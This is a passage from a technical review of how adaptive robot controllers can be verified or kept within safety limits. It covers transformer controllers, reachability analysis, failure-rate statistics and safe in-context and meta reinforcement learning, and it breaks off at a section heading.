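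Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, start from a trained transformer. It reads a window of recent states and a statement of the costs, without being told the equations of the plant. They write its action as the optimal action plus an error e. For a linear plant with state x, this gives

x′ = Fx + Be

where F describes the plant under optimal control, which is stable. If e stays below some limit, x stays in a bounded region, since F keeps shrinking whatever e adds. In the scalar case x′ = 0.5x + e, with e never larger than 0.1, a system that starts within 0.2 of zero stays there.

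The weak point is the limit on e. Bin Mohaya and colleagues set it to the largest output the network could produce plus the largest the optimal controller could require, so it stays the same however well the network learned to imitate the controller. They don't calculate the resulting region for any of their test systems.

Their main result is statistical. For linear plants with quadratic costs, an exact identity links the extra cost of a run to the errors e made during it. For each of 28 simulated systems, they took the worst extra cost in 200 runs as a threshold, then counted how many of 1,000 new runs exceeded it. Physical parameters varied by up to 10% either way. For every system, they have 95% confidence that fewer than 3.1% of such runs exceed the threshold.

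A low violation rate is reassuring only if the threshold is also low. The threshold was less than 10% above the optimal cost for 20 of the 28 systems, but 1,100% above it for an inverted pendulum and 600% above it for a Segway. Both machines fall over without control, and the researchers had to fine-tune a separate copy of the network for each, which changes the weights before the test.

The certificate covers 500 steps of a run that starts with an empty context window, on a plant that doesn't change during the run, so it wouldn't cover a payload being dropped mid-run. Computing the certificate also requires the plant's equations, even though the transformer doesn't use them.

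### A transformer with nothing built in

*One controller to rule them all* (Busetto, Breschi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single in-context network to control a whole class of systems, and supports the idea with numerical results. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on two simulated systems that are naturally unstable. The cartpole is a cart that must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The acrobot is a two-link arm that must swing itself upright and balance with a motor only at its elbow.

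A 12-layer transformer learned to imitate an expert controller that used each system's masses and lengths, although the transformer didn't receive those values. Before each test, it received a record of the system moving with its motor off, for up to 50 steps (1.25 seconds) on the cartpole. It then took control, and its own actions and their results gradually replaced the old record.

Smith and colleagues tested the transformer on 100 cartpoles from the range used in training. With the longest context, it stabilised 86% of them, while a fixed controller designed for the average cartpole stabilised 78%. On 50 acrobots, the transformer stabilised 74% and the fixed controller 26%.

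The acrobot difference is far too large to be luck, but the cartpole difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 systems per controller, the standard error of the cartpole difference is about 5.4 percentage points, so the observed 8 points give p ≈ 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +19. Reliably detecting a true difference of 8 points would take about 360 systems per controller. If both controllers were tested on the same 100 cartpoles, counting the systems on which only one succeeded might show whether the difference is real without new runs, but the paper doesn't give that count.

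Even if the transformer clearly outperformed the fixed controller, that wouldn't show that it was adapting throughout. After long training, it stabilised some cartpoles with a context of a single step, which is too little data to identify three unknown quantities. Smith and colleagues conclude that it had memorised a default behaviour. A recurrent network trained on the same data did about as well overall, so the results don't depend on anything specific to transformers.

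Training noise made the biggest difference. Smith and colleagues had randomly disturbed the expert near the balance point, so the training data included recoveries from small errors. When they left the disturbances out, success on the cartpole fell from 86% to 5%. An undisturbed expert rarely makes the mistakes its imitator will make, so the imitator never learns to correct them. A proof about how closely a network imitates its expert on the expert's own runs would not have revealed this failure.

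As in Jiang and colleagues' toy-car test, extra history sometimes made performance worse. On cartpoles outside the training range, with heavier carts and longer, heavier poles, success was lower with 50 steps of context than with fewer. Smith and colleagues suggest that the extra steps introduced misleading correlations, though they didn't test this explanation. The decline counts against any argument that an adapting controller becomes safer as it gathers evidence, because it occurred on unfamiliar systems, where the robot most needs to learn.

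The network failed on 14 of the 100 familiar cartpoles, so no proof can show that it stabilises every cartpole in its training range from these starting positions. A narrower claim might still be provable, such as that a pole already close to upright stays there for a given range of memories. For the full swing-up, the 100 runs support only a statistical claim of the kind Bin Mohaya and colleagues make. With 95% confidence, the network fails on fewer than about 21% of cartpoles drawn from the same range.

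## Can all the histories a policy may meet be checked before deployment?

There are too many possible histories to test one at a time. If a robot's sensors distinguish only ten observations and its controller runs fifty times a second, one second of operation has 10^50 possible sequences of observations. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 10^41 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

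The count overstates the difficulty, because the plant can't produce most of these sequences and many of the others leave the policy with the same memory. In the toy arm, the past affects what happens next only through three numbers: the height, the speed and the estimate h. An engineer can therefore try to check whole sets of extended states together.

### Enclosing the possible states

Reachability analysis begins with a set containing every state the system might start in. Software computes a set containing every action the network could choose from those states, then a set containing every state the plant could reach next. It repeats this for each time step and checks whether any of the state sets includes an unsafe state.

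The computed sets are usually too large, because exact ones take too much computation. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), for example, replaces each curved function in the plant's equations, such as a sine, with straight-line segments just above and below it. A set that is too large is still sound, so if it contains no unsafe states at any computed step, no real run reaches one during those steps. If it does contain unsafe states, a real run may reach them, or they may lie only in the excess.

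The toy arm shows how quickly the excess can grow. With an empty hand, its equations for one step of 0.02 seconds are

v′ = 0.92v − 0.08y + 0.0196h

y′ = y + 0.02v

h′ = 0.8h

Suppose the arm starts motionless at its set height, with h anywhere from 0 to 2.5 kg. The hand rises at most 4.5 cm, so it never touches a colleague's hand 5 cm above that height. But if the software keeps a separate range for each variable, it calculates the highest possible v′ by combining the highest v and h with the lowest y, although no single run has all three. After 0.6 seconds the enclosure reaches 5.3 cm, and the check reports a collision that can't happen. After five seconds the enclosure reaches 1.2 m, but by then the real hand is back within a tenth of a millimetre of its set point.

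Engineers call this compounding error the wrapping effect. They avoid it by tracking how the variables depend on each other, for example by writing each one as a formula in the starting values. For the toy arm this gives the exact answer, since y at any step is a fixed multiple of the starting h. For a neural network the formulas soon become unwieldy. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two options. The software can bound one step at a time, or it can bound many copies of the loop at once, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

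Training can make a controller much easier to check. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained memoryless controllers for simulated cars and drones and penalised them whenever the enclosure touched an unsafe state. They proved safety for 80 steps of lane following, which has three state variables, and for 15 steps of drone flight, which has twelve. On the lane task, controllers from five other training methods were safe in over 99.9% of sampled runs of 500 steps, but the software could prove them safe from every starting state for only seven or eight steps. A proof that covers only a few steps is therefore weak evidence that a controller is dangerous, because the enclosure may simply have grown too fast.

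### What memory adds

If a controller has memory, the enclosure must also cover its hidden state. Zhang and Xu computed exact reachable sets for a recurrent controller with eight memory units that pushes two carts joined by springs. They modeled the carts with a second recurrent network of four units and computed the sets up to the fifth time step, with steps of 0.1 seconds.

Their networks use units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. If the enclosure allows a unit's input to be either positive or negative, the analysis has to keep both cases. The cumulative number of these undecided units was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps two to five. Nine undecided units allow up to 512 combinations. If the number kept rising by two a step, it would reach about 100 by the fiftieth step, with up to about 10^30 combinations, though a solver could rule out many of them.

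Zhang and Xu can cap this growth by treating only the most influential units exactly and enclosing the rest in triangles, which makes the sets larger. They also run the analysis backwards from an unsafe region to find the starting states that lead there. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that backward sets show in general which states are safe to start from, whereas a forward analysis covers only one chosen starting set. The backward analysis is more useful for an adapting robot, because an engineer could in principle use it to find which memories are dangerous. But the published example starts with an empty memory. Covering a memory formed earlier would mean adding a range for all eight units to the starting set, and a larger starting set leaves more units undecided.

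The network is also only an approximation of the carts. Sidrane and colleagues point out that a proof about a learned approximation of the plant is not guaranteed to hold for the plant itself unless the analysis also bounds the approximation's error. The same caution applies to the proofs by Wu and colleagues, who also used neural networks as their plants.

Ordinary reachability analysis also doesn't account for how likely a state is, so one very improbable gust can make a whole system count as unsafe. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead divide the input space into cells and compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each cell. They applied the method to memoryless networks that steer aircraft away from collisions. Adding memory would greatly increase the computation here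 too. With ten slices per variable, four variables need 10,000 cells, and adding eight memory units raises that to 10^12. Katz and colleagues use small cells only where the network's choice of action is in doubt, which reduces the number of cells, but that number still grows exponentially as variables are added.

### Replacing the memory with a table

If the memory has too many possible values to check, an engineer can replace it with one that has few. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) does this for recurrent policies in worlds with finitely many states, some of which look the same to the robot. In the paper's smallest example, three positions all look blue. A policy that has one memory value and always moves up reaches the goal with probability one third. With two memory values, the policy can alternate between up and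 down, which meets the required probability of at least 90%.

To extract such a policy from a trained network, Carr and colleagues insert a bottleneck of B units, each of which can output only −1, 0 or 1, so the memory has at most 3^B values. They run the modified network in simulation and record which memory value follows which after each action and observation. This record forms a table called a finite-state controller. A program called a model checker combines the table with the model of the world and calculates the probability of meeting the requirement from every state, with no limit on the length of the run. If this probability is too low, they enlarge the table or retrain the network on the situations that failed.

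The largest model had 160,000 states. The extracted table needed only nine memory values, and the whole procedure took 2.3 hours. The table reached its target without hitting an obstacle with probability 0.98. This calculation is exact, but the table still has a 2% chance of failure.

This guarantee covers only the table, not the network it was extracted from. Extraction merges memories that the network keeps separate. Suppose a table for the toy arm had the values "empty", "light" and "heavy", with "light" covering estimates from 2 to 3.5 kg. After a release, the hand rises 3.6 cm if the estimate is 2 kg and 6.3 cm if it is 3.5 kg, so "light" would cover both a miss and a collision. Carr and colleagues compare their tables with other planning methods but not with the original networks, so their results don't show how much of the networks' behaviour was lost in extraction.

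The engineer can avoid this problem by running the table on the robot instead of the network. The proof then applies to the software in use, but the adaptation is coarser. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) makes a similar tradeoff with the controller's inputs. Its controllers give one fixed command across each cell of a finite grid, so reachability analysis needs much less computation. A failed check yields constraints for repairing the controller.

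Either way, the proof applies to a model and not to the actual system, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) stresses. A grid world with known probabilities is very different from a kitchen, and robots that need to adapt usually work in surroundings that nobody could model in advance.

### Which memories can actually occur?

An enclosure of the hidden state also contains memories that no real history would produce. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how misleading these memories can be. Their method, RNN-ProVe, fixes the robot's position and estimates what share of its feasible memories would lead to a bad action there. They estimate the share because they prove that computing it exactly is #P-hard, a class of counting problems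 with no known efficient method.

While a policy trains, RNN-ProVe records which hidden states occur in which positions, and a second network learns to recognise feasible pairs. RNN-ProVe then draws hidden states at random, discards those the second network rejects, and counts how many of the rest lead to a violation. On a simulated 4×4 grid with obstacles, 24% of random hidden states led to violations, compared with 1.4% of feasible ones. Most of the apparent failures therefore came from histories that couldn't have happened.

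On an 8×8 grid, about 13% of feasible memories led to a collision, mostly near particular obstacles, although the policies had scored well in training. This is direct evidence that good average performance can hide dangerous histories. The method gives every feasible memory equal weight, but a robot may meet some far more often than others, so the share of runs that end in a collision may differ from 13%.

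RNN-ProVe also produces its estimates quickly. It handled 32 memory units in 0.05 seconds, while an exhaustive method took over 17 minutes with eight units and reached its 45-minute limit with twelve. The weak point for an adapting robot is the second network, which learned from training episodes which memory states are feasible. If a worn joint or an unfamiliar floor produces a new kind of memory state after deployment, RNN-ProVe may have discarded it as impossible.

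For transformers, the statistical certificate of Bin Mohaya and colleagues covers runs of 500 steps, whereas the enclosure proofs above cover runs of at most 80. The table gives the largest case from each approach.

| Work | Memory | What the check covers | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | None | 80 steps with 3 state variables, 15 steps with 12 | Proof for a learned plant model |
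| Zhang and Xu | 8 units, plus 4 in the plant model | States up to the fifth step | Exact reachable sets |
| Carr and colleagues | 9 table values | Runs of any length in a model with 160,000 states | Exact probability for the table |
| Marzari and Marchesini | 32 units | Choice of action from a given position | Estimate within about 2 percentage points |
| Bin Mohaya and colleagues | Window of recent states | 500 steps on each of 28 simulated systems | Statistical bound on extra cost |

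By comparison, RoboTTT's fast weights carry information across 8,000 steps. The proofs would have to improve enormously to cover that kind of robot.

### A certified region of weights

If engineers can't check every controller that adaptation might produce, they can certify a set of controllers as safe and keep adaptation within that set. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for policies whose weights change through retraining. It starts with a policy that is safe on its first task and a rule that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. It then finds a range for each weight such that any combination of weights within the ranges still chooses a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists. During retraining on a second task, it clips every weight back into its range after each update.

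The certified condition is slightly stricter than safety itself. If at most M actions are safe in any state, the policy must give the safe actions a total probability above M/(1 + M). When M is 2, this threshold is two thirds, so at least one safe action has a probability above one third, while the unsafe actions together have less than one third. The most likely action is therefore always safe. Unlike the safety condition, the total probability changes smoothly with the weights, so the software can bound it over a whole region.

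On a 4×4 grid with holes in the ice, Anisimov and colleagues retrained policies for a new arrangement of holes and tested them again on the old one. Over ten training runs, the certified policies never fell into a hole. Ordinary retraining left one policy in ten safe, and a standard method for limiting forgetting left six in ten. Policies from all three methods solved the new task every time. On larger grids, the certified policies did slightly worse on the new task.

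The guarantee covers only the old task. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, a safe action in every dangerous state, a starting policy that already meets the stricter condition, and a robot that always takes its most likely action. The labels cover only one step ahead, which suits a grid better than a moving arm, because the arm's speed may make a collision unavoidable well before contact.

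These policies have no memory, but an engineer can apply the same idea to in-context adaptation by restricting the memory instead of the weights. With the weights fixed, the engineer would look for a region of hidden states in which the policy always acts safely, then clip the memory into that region after every update.

The toy arm shows the difficulty, because a limit on h that protects a person above the arm endangers anyone below it. When the hand is empty and a colleague is 5 cm above it, the safe region for h is roughly 0 to 2.8 kg. If the software caps h at 2.8 kg and the arm then picks up 5 kg, the controller pushes up with 21.6 newtons too little force, and the hand sags 54 cm before the soft spring makes up the difference.

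The region of safe memories therefore depends on the physical state, including the actual load in the hand. This makes it a set of extended states, the same kind of forward-invariant set that is hard to compute for a trained network. SafeAdapt avoids the problem because its certificate requires safe actions in every state of a short list, but no such list exists for a robot with continuous motion and a memory of several hundred numbers.

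### Counting clean deployments

When a proof is out of reach, an engineer can run the robot many times and count failures. Suppose each deployment fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n deployments without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To show that a robot fails in fewer than one deployment in 10,000, its developers need about 30,000 deployments without a failure. If one deployment fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

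This takes far fewer samples than estimating an arbitrary failure rate. Marzari and Marchesini use ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, which guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ whatever the true rate is. Guaranteeing an error of at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes 184 million samples.

The 3/n bound requires no knowledge of the network or the plant, so it applies equally to a toy arm and to a robot run by a general-purpose model. But each trial must be a whole deployment, from when the memory starts fresh until somebody clears it. A controller running fifty times a second takes 30,000 steps in ten minutes, but ten minutes without a failure count as at most one trial, because each step begins with the memory the last one left, which makes the steps far from independent.

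Testing only short deployments is just as misleading. The drifting controller that took 32.5 hours to become unstable would pass 30,000 ten-hour tests but fail in every two-day deployment.

If a deployment is an eight-hour shift, 30,000 of them take 240,000 hours, or 100 days for 100 robots working around the clock. For a robot that never clears its memory, one deployment is its whole working life, and no developer can observe 30,000 of those. Robots that share an archive of lessons aren't independent, since one false lesson could make them all fail.

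Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states for each task and saw no failure from their own controllers within 500 steps. By the same rule, the failure rate is below about three in ten million at 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to the simulated plant and to starting states drawn in the same way. A real drone may differ from its simulation in ways that none of the runs included.

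The bound also stops applying when conditions change, because it limits the average failure rate over the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose floors are wet in 1% of trials, and the robot fails in one wet trial in 1,000 and never on a dry floor. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so it has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If its owner moves it to a fish market where the floor is always wet, it will fail ten times as often as the certified limit of one in 10,000 allows. If a condition makes up a share q of n trials, completing them all without a failure supports a bound of only about 3/(nq) on the failure rate in that condition, which is 1% for the wet floors.

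New weights, a new gripper or a longer shift can invalidate the bound in the same way. Adaptation may help the robot cope with such a change, but the old trials can't show that it will, because they contain few or none of the histories the change produces. Searching for bad histories can expose some failures sooner, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Otherwise, the developers have to repeat the trials under the new conditions or rely on checks while the robot is running.

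## Can a robot stay within a safety limit while it is still working out its task?

When a robot starts an unfamiliar task, it may not know which actions cause harm, and trying them may be the only way to find out. SafeDarkRoom, a simulated test built by Moeini and colleagues, is a simple version of this problem. An agent starts in the middle of a 9×9 grid that contains a goal and 25 obstacles. It can sense its own position but not the goal or the obstacles. It discovers an obstacle only by stepping on it, which adds a cost of 1, so it can be sure of zero cost only by standing still. If the obstacles were spread evenly, a walk across eight unfamiliar cells would hit 2.5 of them on average.

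A better learning algorithm can't prevent this initial harm, because the agent starts with no information about this particular grid. The agent can only explore sparingly and avoid repeating its mistakes. Researchers therefore usually allow some harm and set a limit on it.

### A budget for every episode

Moeini and colleagues state the problem as follows. A policy with fixed weights performs K episodes of a task it never met in training, and its memory carries over from each episode to the next. Let G_k be the total reward in episode k, C_k the total cost, and δ the safety budget. The aim is to

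maximise E[G₁ + … + G_K]

subject to E[C_k] ≤ δ for every k from 1 to K.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition, in which only the average cost over the K episodes has to stay within δ. With 20 episodes and δ = 1, an agent could incur a cost of 20 in the first episode and none afterwards. The stricter condition rules this out, which matters if the robot makes its first attempt next to people.

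Even the stricter condition limits only the expected cost, which can hide rare but severe harm, as with the toy arm. With δ = 1, an agent stays within the limit if 99 of every 100 episodes have zero cost and the other has a cost of 100. The limit still restricts how often this can happen. If costs can't be negative, the probability that an episode has a cost of c or more is at most δ/c (Markov's inequality), so a cost of 100 can occur in at most 1% of episodes.

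### SCARED

Moeini and colleagues' training method, SCARED, adapts the Lagrange multiplier, a standard technique for constrained problems. Training penalizes the agent's reward by the amount it exceeds its safety limit, multiplied by a weight λ. It raises λ when the agent is over the limit and lowers λ when the agent is under it.

A separate penalty weight for each episode would match the problem exactly, but the designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance. The weights for later episodes would also get fewer updates whenever a training run was short, which makes training unstable. A single shared weight, λ, lets a safe episode cancel out an unsafe one. Suppose the limit is 2 per episode and an agent's two episodes score 4 and 0 on the safety measure. The first is 2 over the limit and the second is 2 under, so the penalty is λ(2 − 2) = 0, even though the first episode broke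 the limit.

SCARED keeps the single price but counts only the overspending. It chooses the policy that maximises

E[ΣG_k] − λ · Σ max(0, E[C_k] − δ)

and then updates the price from the worst episode:

λ′ = max(0, λ + η · max_k(E[C_k] − δ))

where η is a step size. In the example the penalty is now 2λ. An episode within budget adds no penalty, so the training doesn't push the agent to be more cautious than the user asked. The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input. Training draws budgets at random from a range, which lets a user choose one later without retraining.

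Moeini and colleagues prove that these updates can come to rest only at a policy that solves the constrained problem, and that every solution is a resting point for a suitable λ. The proof assumes that expected rewards and costs are bounded and change continuously with the policy, that an optimal policy within the budget exists, and that there is no duality gap, meaning the right λ can achieve exactly the best return the budget allows. Whether training reaches a resting point remains open.

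A more serious gap for a robot is that these updates can be applied only to the training tasks, while the budget is supposed to hold on new ones too. A policy that stays within budget on every training task may exceed it on a new one. The theorem doesn't limit by how much, so evidence about new tasks has to come from experiments.

Those experiments used five simulated benchmarks, which later studies have adopted with small changes. One is SafeDarkRoom. In two others, a simple wheeled robot (Point) or a small car (Car) drives to a goal among hazards, with its range sensor disabled so that it can't see the goal or the hazards. In the last two, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a four-legged one (Ant) earn reward for speed but incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit that they have to discover.

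In the first three benchmarks, goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. In SafeDarkRoom, a cell four steps from the centre has about a seventh of the centre's sampling weight in training and about seven times its weight in testing. The training and test layouts still overlap, but the agent can't succeed only by repeating what worked in training. The running tasks are easier because the test speed limits are new values from the same range as the training ones.

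Curves from Moeini and colleagues show that on all five benchmarks, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes, and a larger budget led to a higher return. The Q-barrier paper gives averages for its own SCARED policy, trained as the base for a runtime filter. That policy's mean cost per episode was 1.66 in SafeDarkRoom, where test budgets averaged 8. In the running tasks, where budgets averaged 2.5, it was 1.84 for HalfCheetah and 1.34 for Ant.

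SCARED stayed well under its budget, and in SafeDarkRoom this caution lost a lot of reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and Moeini and colleagues' setup has 50 episodes per task. With a budget near 1, SCARED's total return stayed below 10. The same policy with the filter exceeded 40 without going over budget, so the task didn't require so much caution.

SCARED performed better with a longer memory. Its standard window of 1,500 steps covers all 50 SafeDarkRoom episodes at their maximum length of 30 steps, while a window of 150 steps covers only five. An agent with the short window probably forgets where it hit obstacles and has to hit them again to relearn where they are.

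### Learning from a cautious teacher

Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD) trains a transformer to imitate the learning histories of a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step, the transformer also receives the reward it should still collect and how much of its safety limit remains.

Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with Safe AD, which was competitive only in SafeDarkRoom. Even there, Safe AD's total return tended to fall as its budget grew. In the two driving tasks, its return improved but its cost didn't fall. With Ant, its cost rose and its return declined.

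The learning histories may explain much of this. For the driving and running tasks, the algorithm that produced them had a single cost limit of zero and began with a long period of exploration that exceeded that limit. A transformer that imitates these histories has no examples of careful exploration, or of how behaviour should change when the limit is higher.

The same group later revised the method in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), which first reports how badly the original performed. In HalfCheetah, the original never incurred any cost, but its return was negative in every episode. In the car task, it reached the goal only about 5% of the time. An agent can therefore have a perfect safety record without doing anything useful, so a cost figure means little without the return.

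The revision replaces the learning histories with those of a hand-written teacher, which has no more information about the task than the student will have. The teacher first searches. In a larger version of the grid, it tries a new move with probability

0.1 + 0.9 · B/B_max

where B is the remaining budget and B_max is the largest budget in the range, here 15. Otherwise it waits, but never more than twice in a row. With the full 15 left it explores at every step, and with 3 left it explores 28% of the time unless it has already waited twice. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it follows the shortest path it knows to be free of obstacles. In the running tasks, the teacher speeds up in small steps until it incurs a cost, then drops back to the last speed that was free.

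Kwon and colleagues gave the teacher a different budget for each history, so that the student could learn how behaviour should change with the budget. In the grid, this raised the student's return and lowered its cost compared with training on the largest budget alone. In the driving tasks, it nearly doubled the return, but costs rose in some cases and fell in others.

The teacher itself exceeded the budget in about 5% of grid episodes and in 12% to 33% of driving episodes, depending on the task and on how well trained its low-level controller was. A student that imitated this teacher perfectly would exceed the budget just as often.

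### A-Lag

Kwon and colleagues' second change, A-Lag, moves the Lagrange multiplier from training to deployment. An added part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The policy then chooses actions with probabilities

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a))

so a higher λ shifts probability towards actions with a low predicted cost. After each episode, the software updates λ from the cost C_k that the agent actually incurred:

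λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η · (C_k − δ)/B_max

and keeps the result between 0 and a cap, λ_max. The trained weights don't change. In the terms used for the extended state, λ is one more hidden variable with an update rule that an engineer wrote by hand.

In the grid, η and λ_max are both 1. Suppose the budget is 5 and the first episode, which always uses λ = 0, costs 11. Then

λ₂ = 0 + (11 − 5)/15 = 0.4

Suppose that in some cell the network would go left with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4, and the predicted costs, on the scale used in training, are 2 and 0. The new weights are 0.6 · e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.27 for left and 0.4 for up, so the chance of going left drops from 60% to 40%. If the second episode has a cost of only 2, λ falls to 0.4 + (2 − 5)/15 = 0.2, and the agent again gives less weight to predicted costs.

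The correction can be too weak when the network strongly favors one action. Even at the cap, a network that would otherwise go left with probability 0.9 would still do so 55% of the time. A-Lag also gives no extra protection during the first episode, when the agent has the least information about the task, because λ is still zero.

Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. In a real deployment, different actions produce a different history, and the prediction covers only one step. They write that the result "does not guarantee that the budget is met".

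The table compares the revised Safe AD with A-Lag on test tasks, averaged over three training runs. Safe AD's figure comes first in each pair. The last column is the excess cost divided by the share of episodes over budget.

| Benchmark | Budgets | Final return | Mean cost per episode | Episodes over budget | Average overspend in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1–15 | 0.894, 0.832 | 3.85, 3.45 | 22.9%, 18.0% | 2.6, 2.2 |
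| Point | 10–50 | 0.173, 0.164 | 10.04, 9.69 | 13.9%, 13.7% | 30, 28 |
| Car | 10–50 | 0.489, 0.461 | 14.77, 11.80 | 20.7%, 16.4% | 28, 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 0–15 | 206.7, 218.5 | 3.70, 3.59 | 12.3%, 15.8% | 20, 13 |
| Ant | 0–15 | 350.9, 286.4 | 5.55, 4.08 | 35.6%, 18.4% | 6, 12 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost in all five environments and a lower final return in four. The cost differences for Point and HalfCheetah are small enough that the choice of test tasks could explain them. When Kwon and colleagues trained on other mixtures of teacher data, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 comparisons, which isn't far from what chance would produce.

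A fairer test of the multiplier uses the same trained network with λ held at zero, because two separately trained networks differ partly by chance. Here, the multiplier lowered the mean cost in four of the five environments. In Ant it raised the cost from 3.54 to 4.08, so it doesn't explain A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD there. The multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments, though only slightly in Point.

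The last two columns show budget overruns that a mean cost can conceal. For Point, A-Lag's mean cost of 9.69 is less than a third of the average budget of 30, yet about one episode in seven exceeded the budget, by 28 on average. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but exceeded the budget more often. In Ant, it exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much when it did. Earlier work on these benchmarks judged safety by mean cost, and Kwon and colleagues argue that studies should also report how often and by how much an agent exceeds its budget.

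Safe AD may also have a memory problem in Ant. It exceeded the safety limit less often in the second episode, then more often again. The transformer's window holds 400 steps, or two episodes, so the steps in which it first discovered the speed limit may have dropped out of the window by the fourth episode. Kwon and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Adapting by gradient steps

Other methods adapt by changing the weights. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains starting weights so that a few steps of gradient descent produce a good policy for a new task. A safe version adds a penalty for unsafe behavior. Because each step produces a new policy, a safety guarantee has to cover the intermediate policies as well as the final one.

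Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first limits on constraint violation for this kind of method. These apply to the average over tasks, so good behaviour on some tasks can offset a large violation on another. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) presents SafeMeta, which trains a starting policy that already respects the constraints, then computes each new policy from a formula meant to raise the reward without breaking them. Xu and Zhu claim that the constraints hold at every step of adaptation, which they call anytime safety. They report strict compliance on running and navigation tasks, with up to 50% less computing time in testing than earlier methods.

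A "step" here is a change of policy, not a movement of the robot. The guarantee also assumes that the test task is known, as Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. A robot that has to discover its task from experience doesn't meet that condition.

Experiments give conflicting results on how much this matters. Moeini and colleagues found that SafeMeta earned high returns in the running tasks but didn't reduce its violations, and that its behaviour hardly changed with the budget. In the Q-barrier paper's HalfCheetah tests, SafeMeta's average cost was about 6 when the budget was 1. Both sets of tests come from a group with a competing method. The tasks have hidden hazards and favour agents that remember earlier episodes, which SafeMeta doesn't do. Ni and Kamgarpour, who also have a competing method, used SafeMeta in a small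 grid world as an example of a method that explores safely.

Ni and Kamgarpour's own algorithm makes no gradient steps on the new task. Training produces one cautious policy that is safe on every task, and a collection of bolder policies, each suited to some of the tasks. On a new task, the robot starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in a bold one:

π = (1 − α) · π_cautious + α · π_bold

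The share α starts at zero and grows as long as the observed rewards and costs match the predictions from training. If they don't, the algorithm discards that bold policy and tries another. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the robot uses has an expected cost within the limit.

This requires a policy that is safe on every possible task with some margin, and a new task drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can learn much faster than theirs. Halving the margin at least quadruples the number of interactions required. If many physical properties can vary evenly over wide ranges, the number of training tasks needed grows exponentially with the number of properties. Prior training then helps little.

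The guarantee also depends heavily on averaging across runs. At the start of each run, the robot picks the cautious or the bold policy at random and follows it to the end, rather than blending the two. Suppose the limit is 1, the cautious policy has a cost of 0 and the bold one has a cost of 10. If the robot picks the bold policy with probability α = 0.1, the expected cost is exactly 1, which satisfies the limit, but one run in ten has a cost ten times the limit.

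### A limit at every moment

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) reject average budgets for this reason in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. They require that, with high probability, the robot satisfies its constraints in every state it visits. Their central quantity is a safety value, the probability that the robot never enters an unsafe state from now on. It depends on both the physical state and the robot's belief about its task, as in Hu and colleagues' study of a car approaching a person.

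Whether a robot will ever break a safety limit is hard to learn from finite experience, so the training uses a substitute in which each run has a fixed probability of ending at every step. If that probability were 1%, a run would last about 100 more steps on average, or two seconds at fifty steps a second. A danger that took a minute to develop would then hardly affect the safety value. Li, Tang and Azizan prove that the substitute approaches the true value as the ending probability goes to zero.

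During deployment, the weights stay fixed and a network computes the belief from the history. A task policy proposes each action, and a second policy trained only for safety takes over if the predicted safety value is too low. In two simulated HalfCheetah tests, this kept violations near zero with competitive returns. A comparison method that limited only the average cost reduced violations but didn't bring them close to zero.

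These tests were easier than SafeDarkRoom in one respect, because the speed limit was the same for every task within each test and only the desired direction or speed varied. The robot had to work out what to do, but it had already learned in training what was dangerous. If the hazard is hidden, even the best possible safety value may be far below 1. Suppose a robot has to cross one of two planks that look the same, one of which is rotten, and it can't test them first. No policy that crosses can have more than a 50% chance of staying safe.

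### When nobody reports the cost

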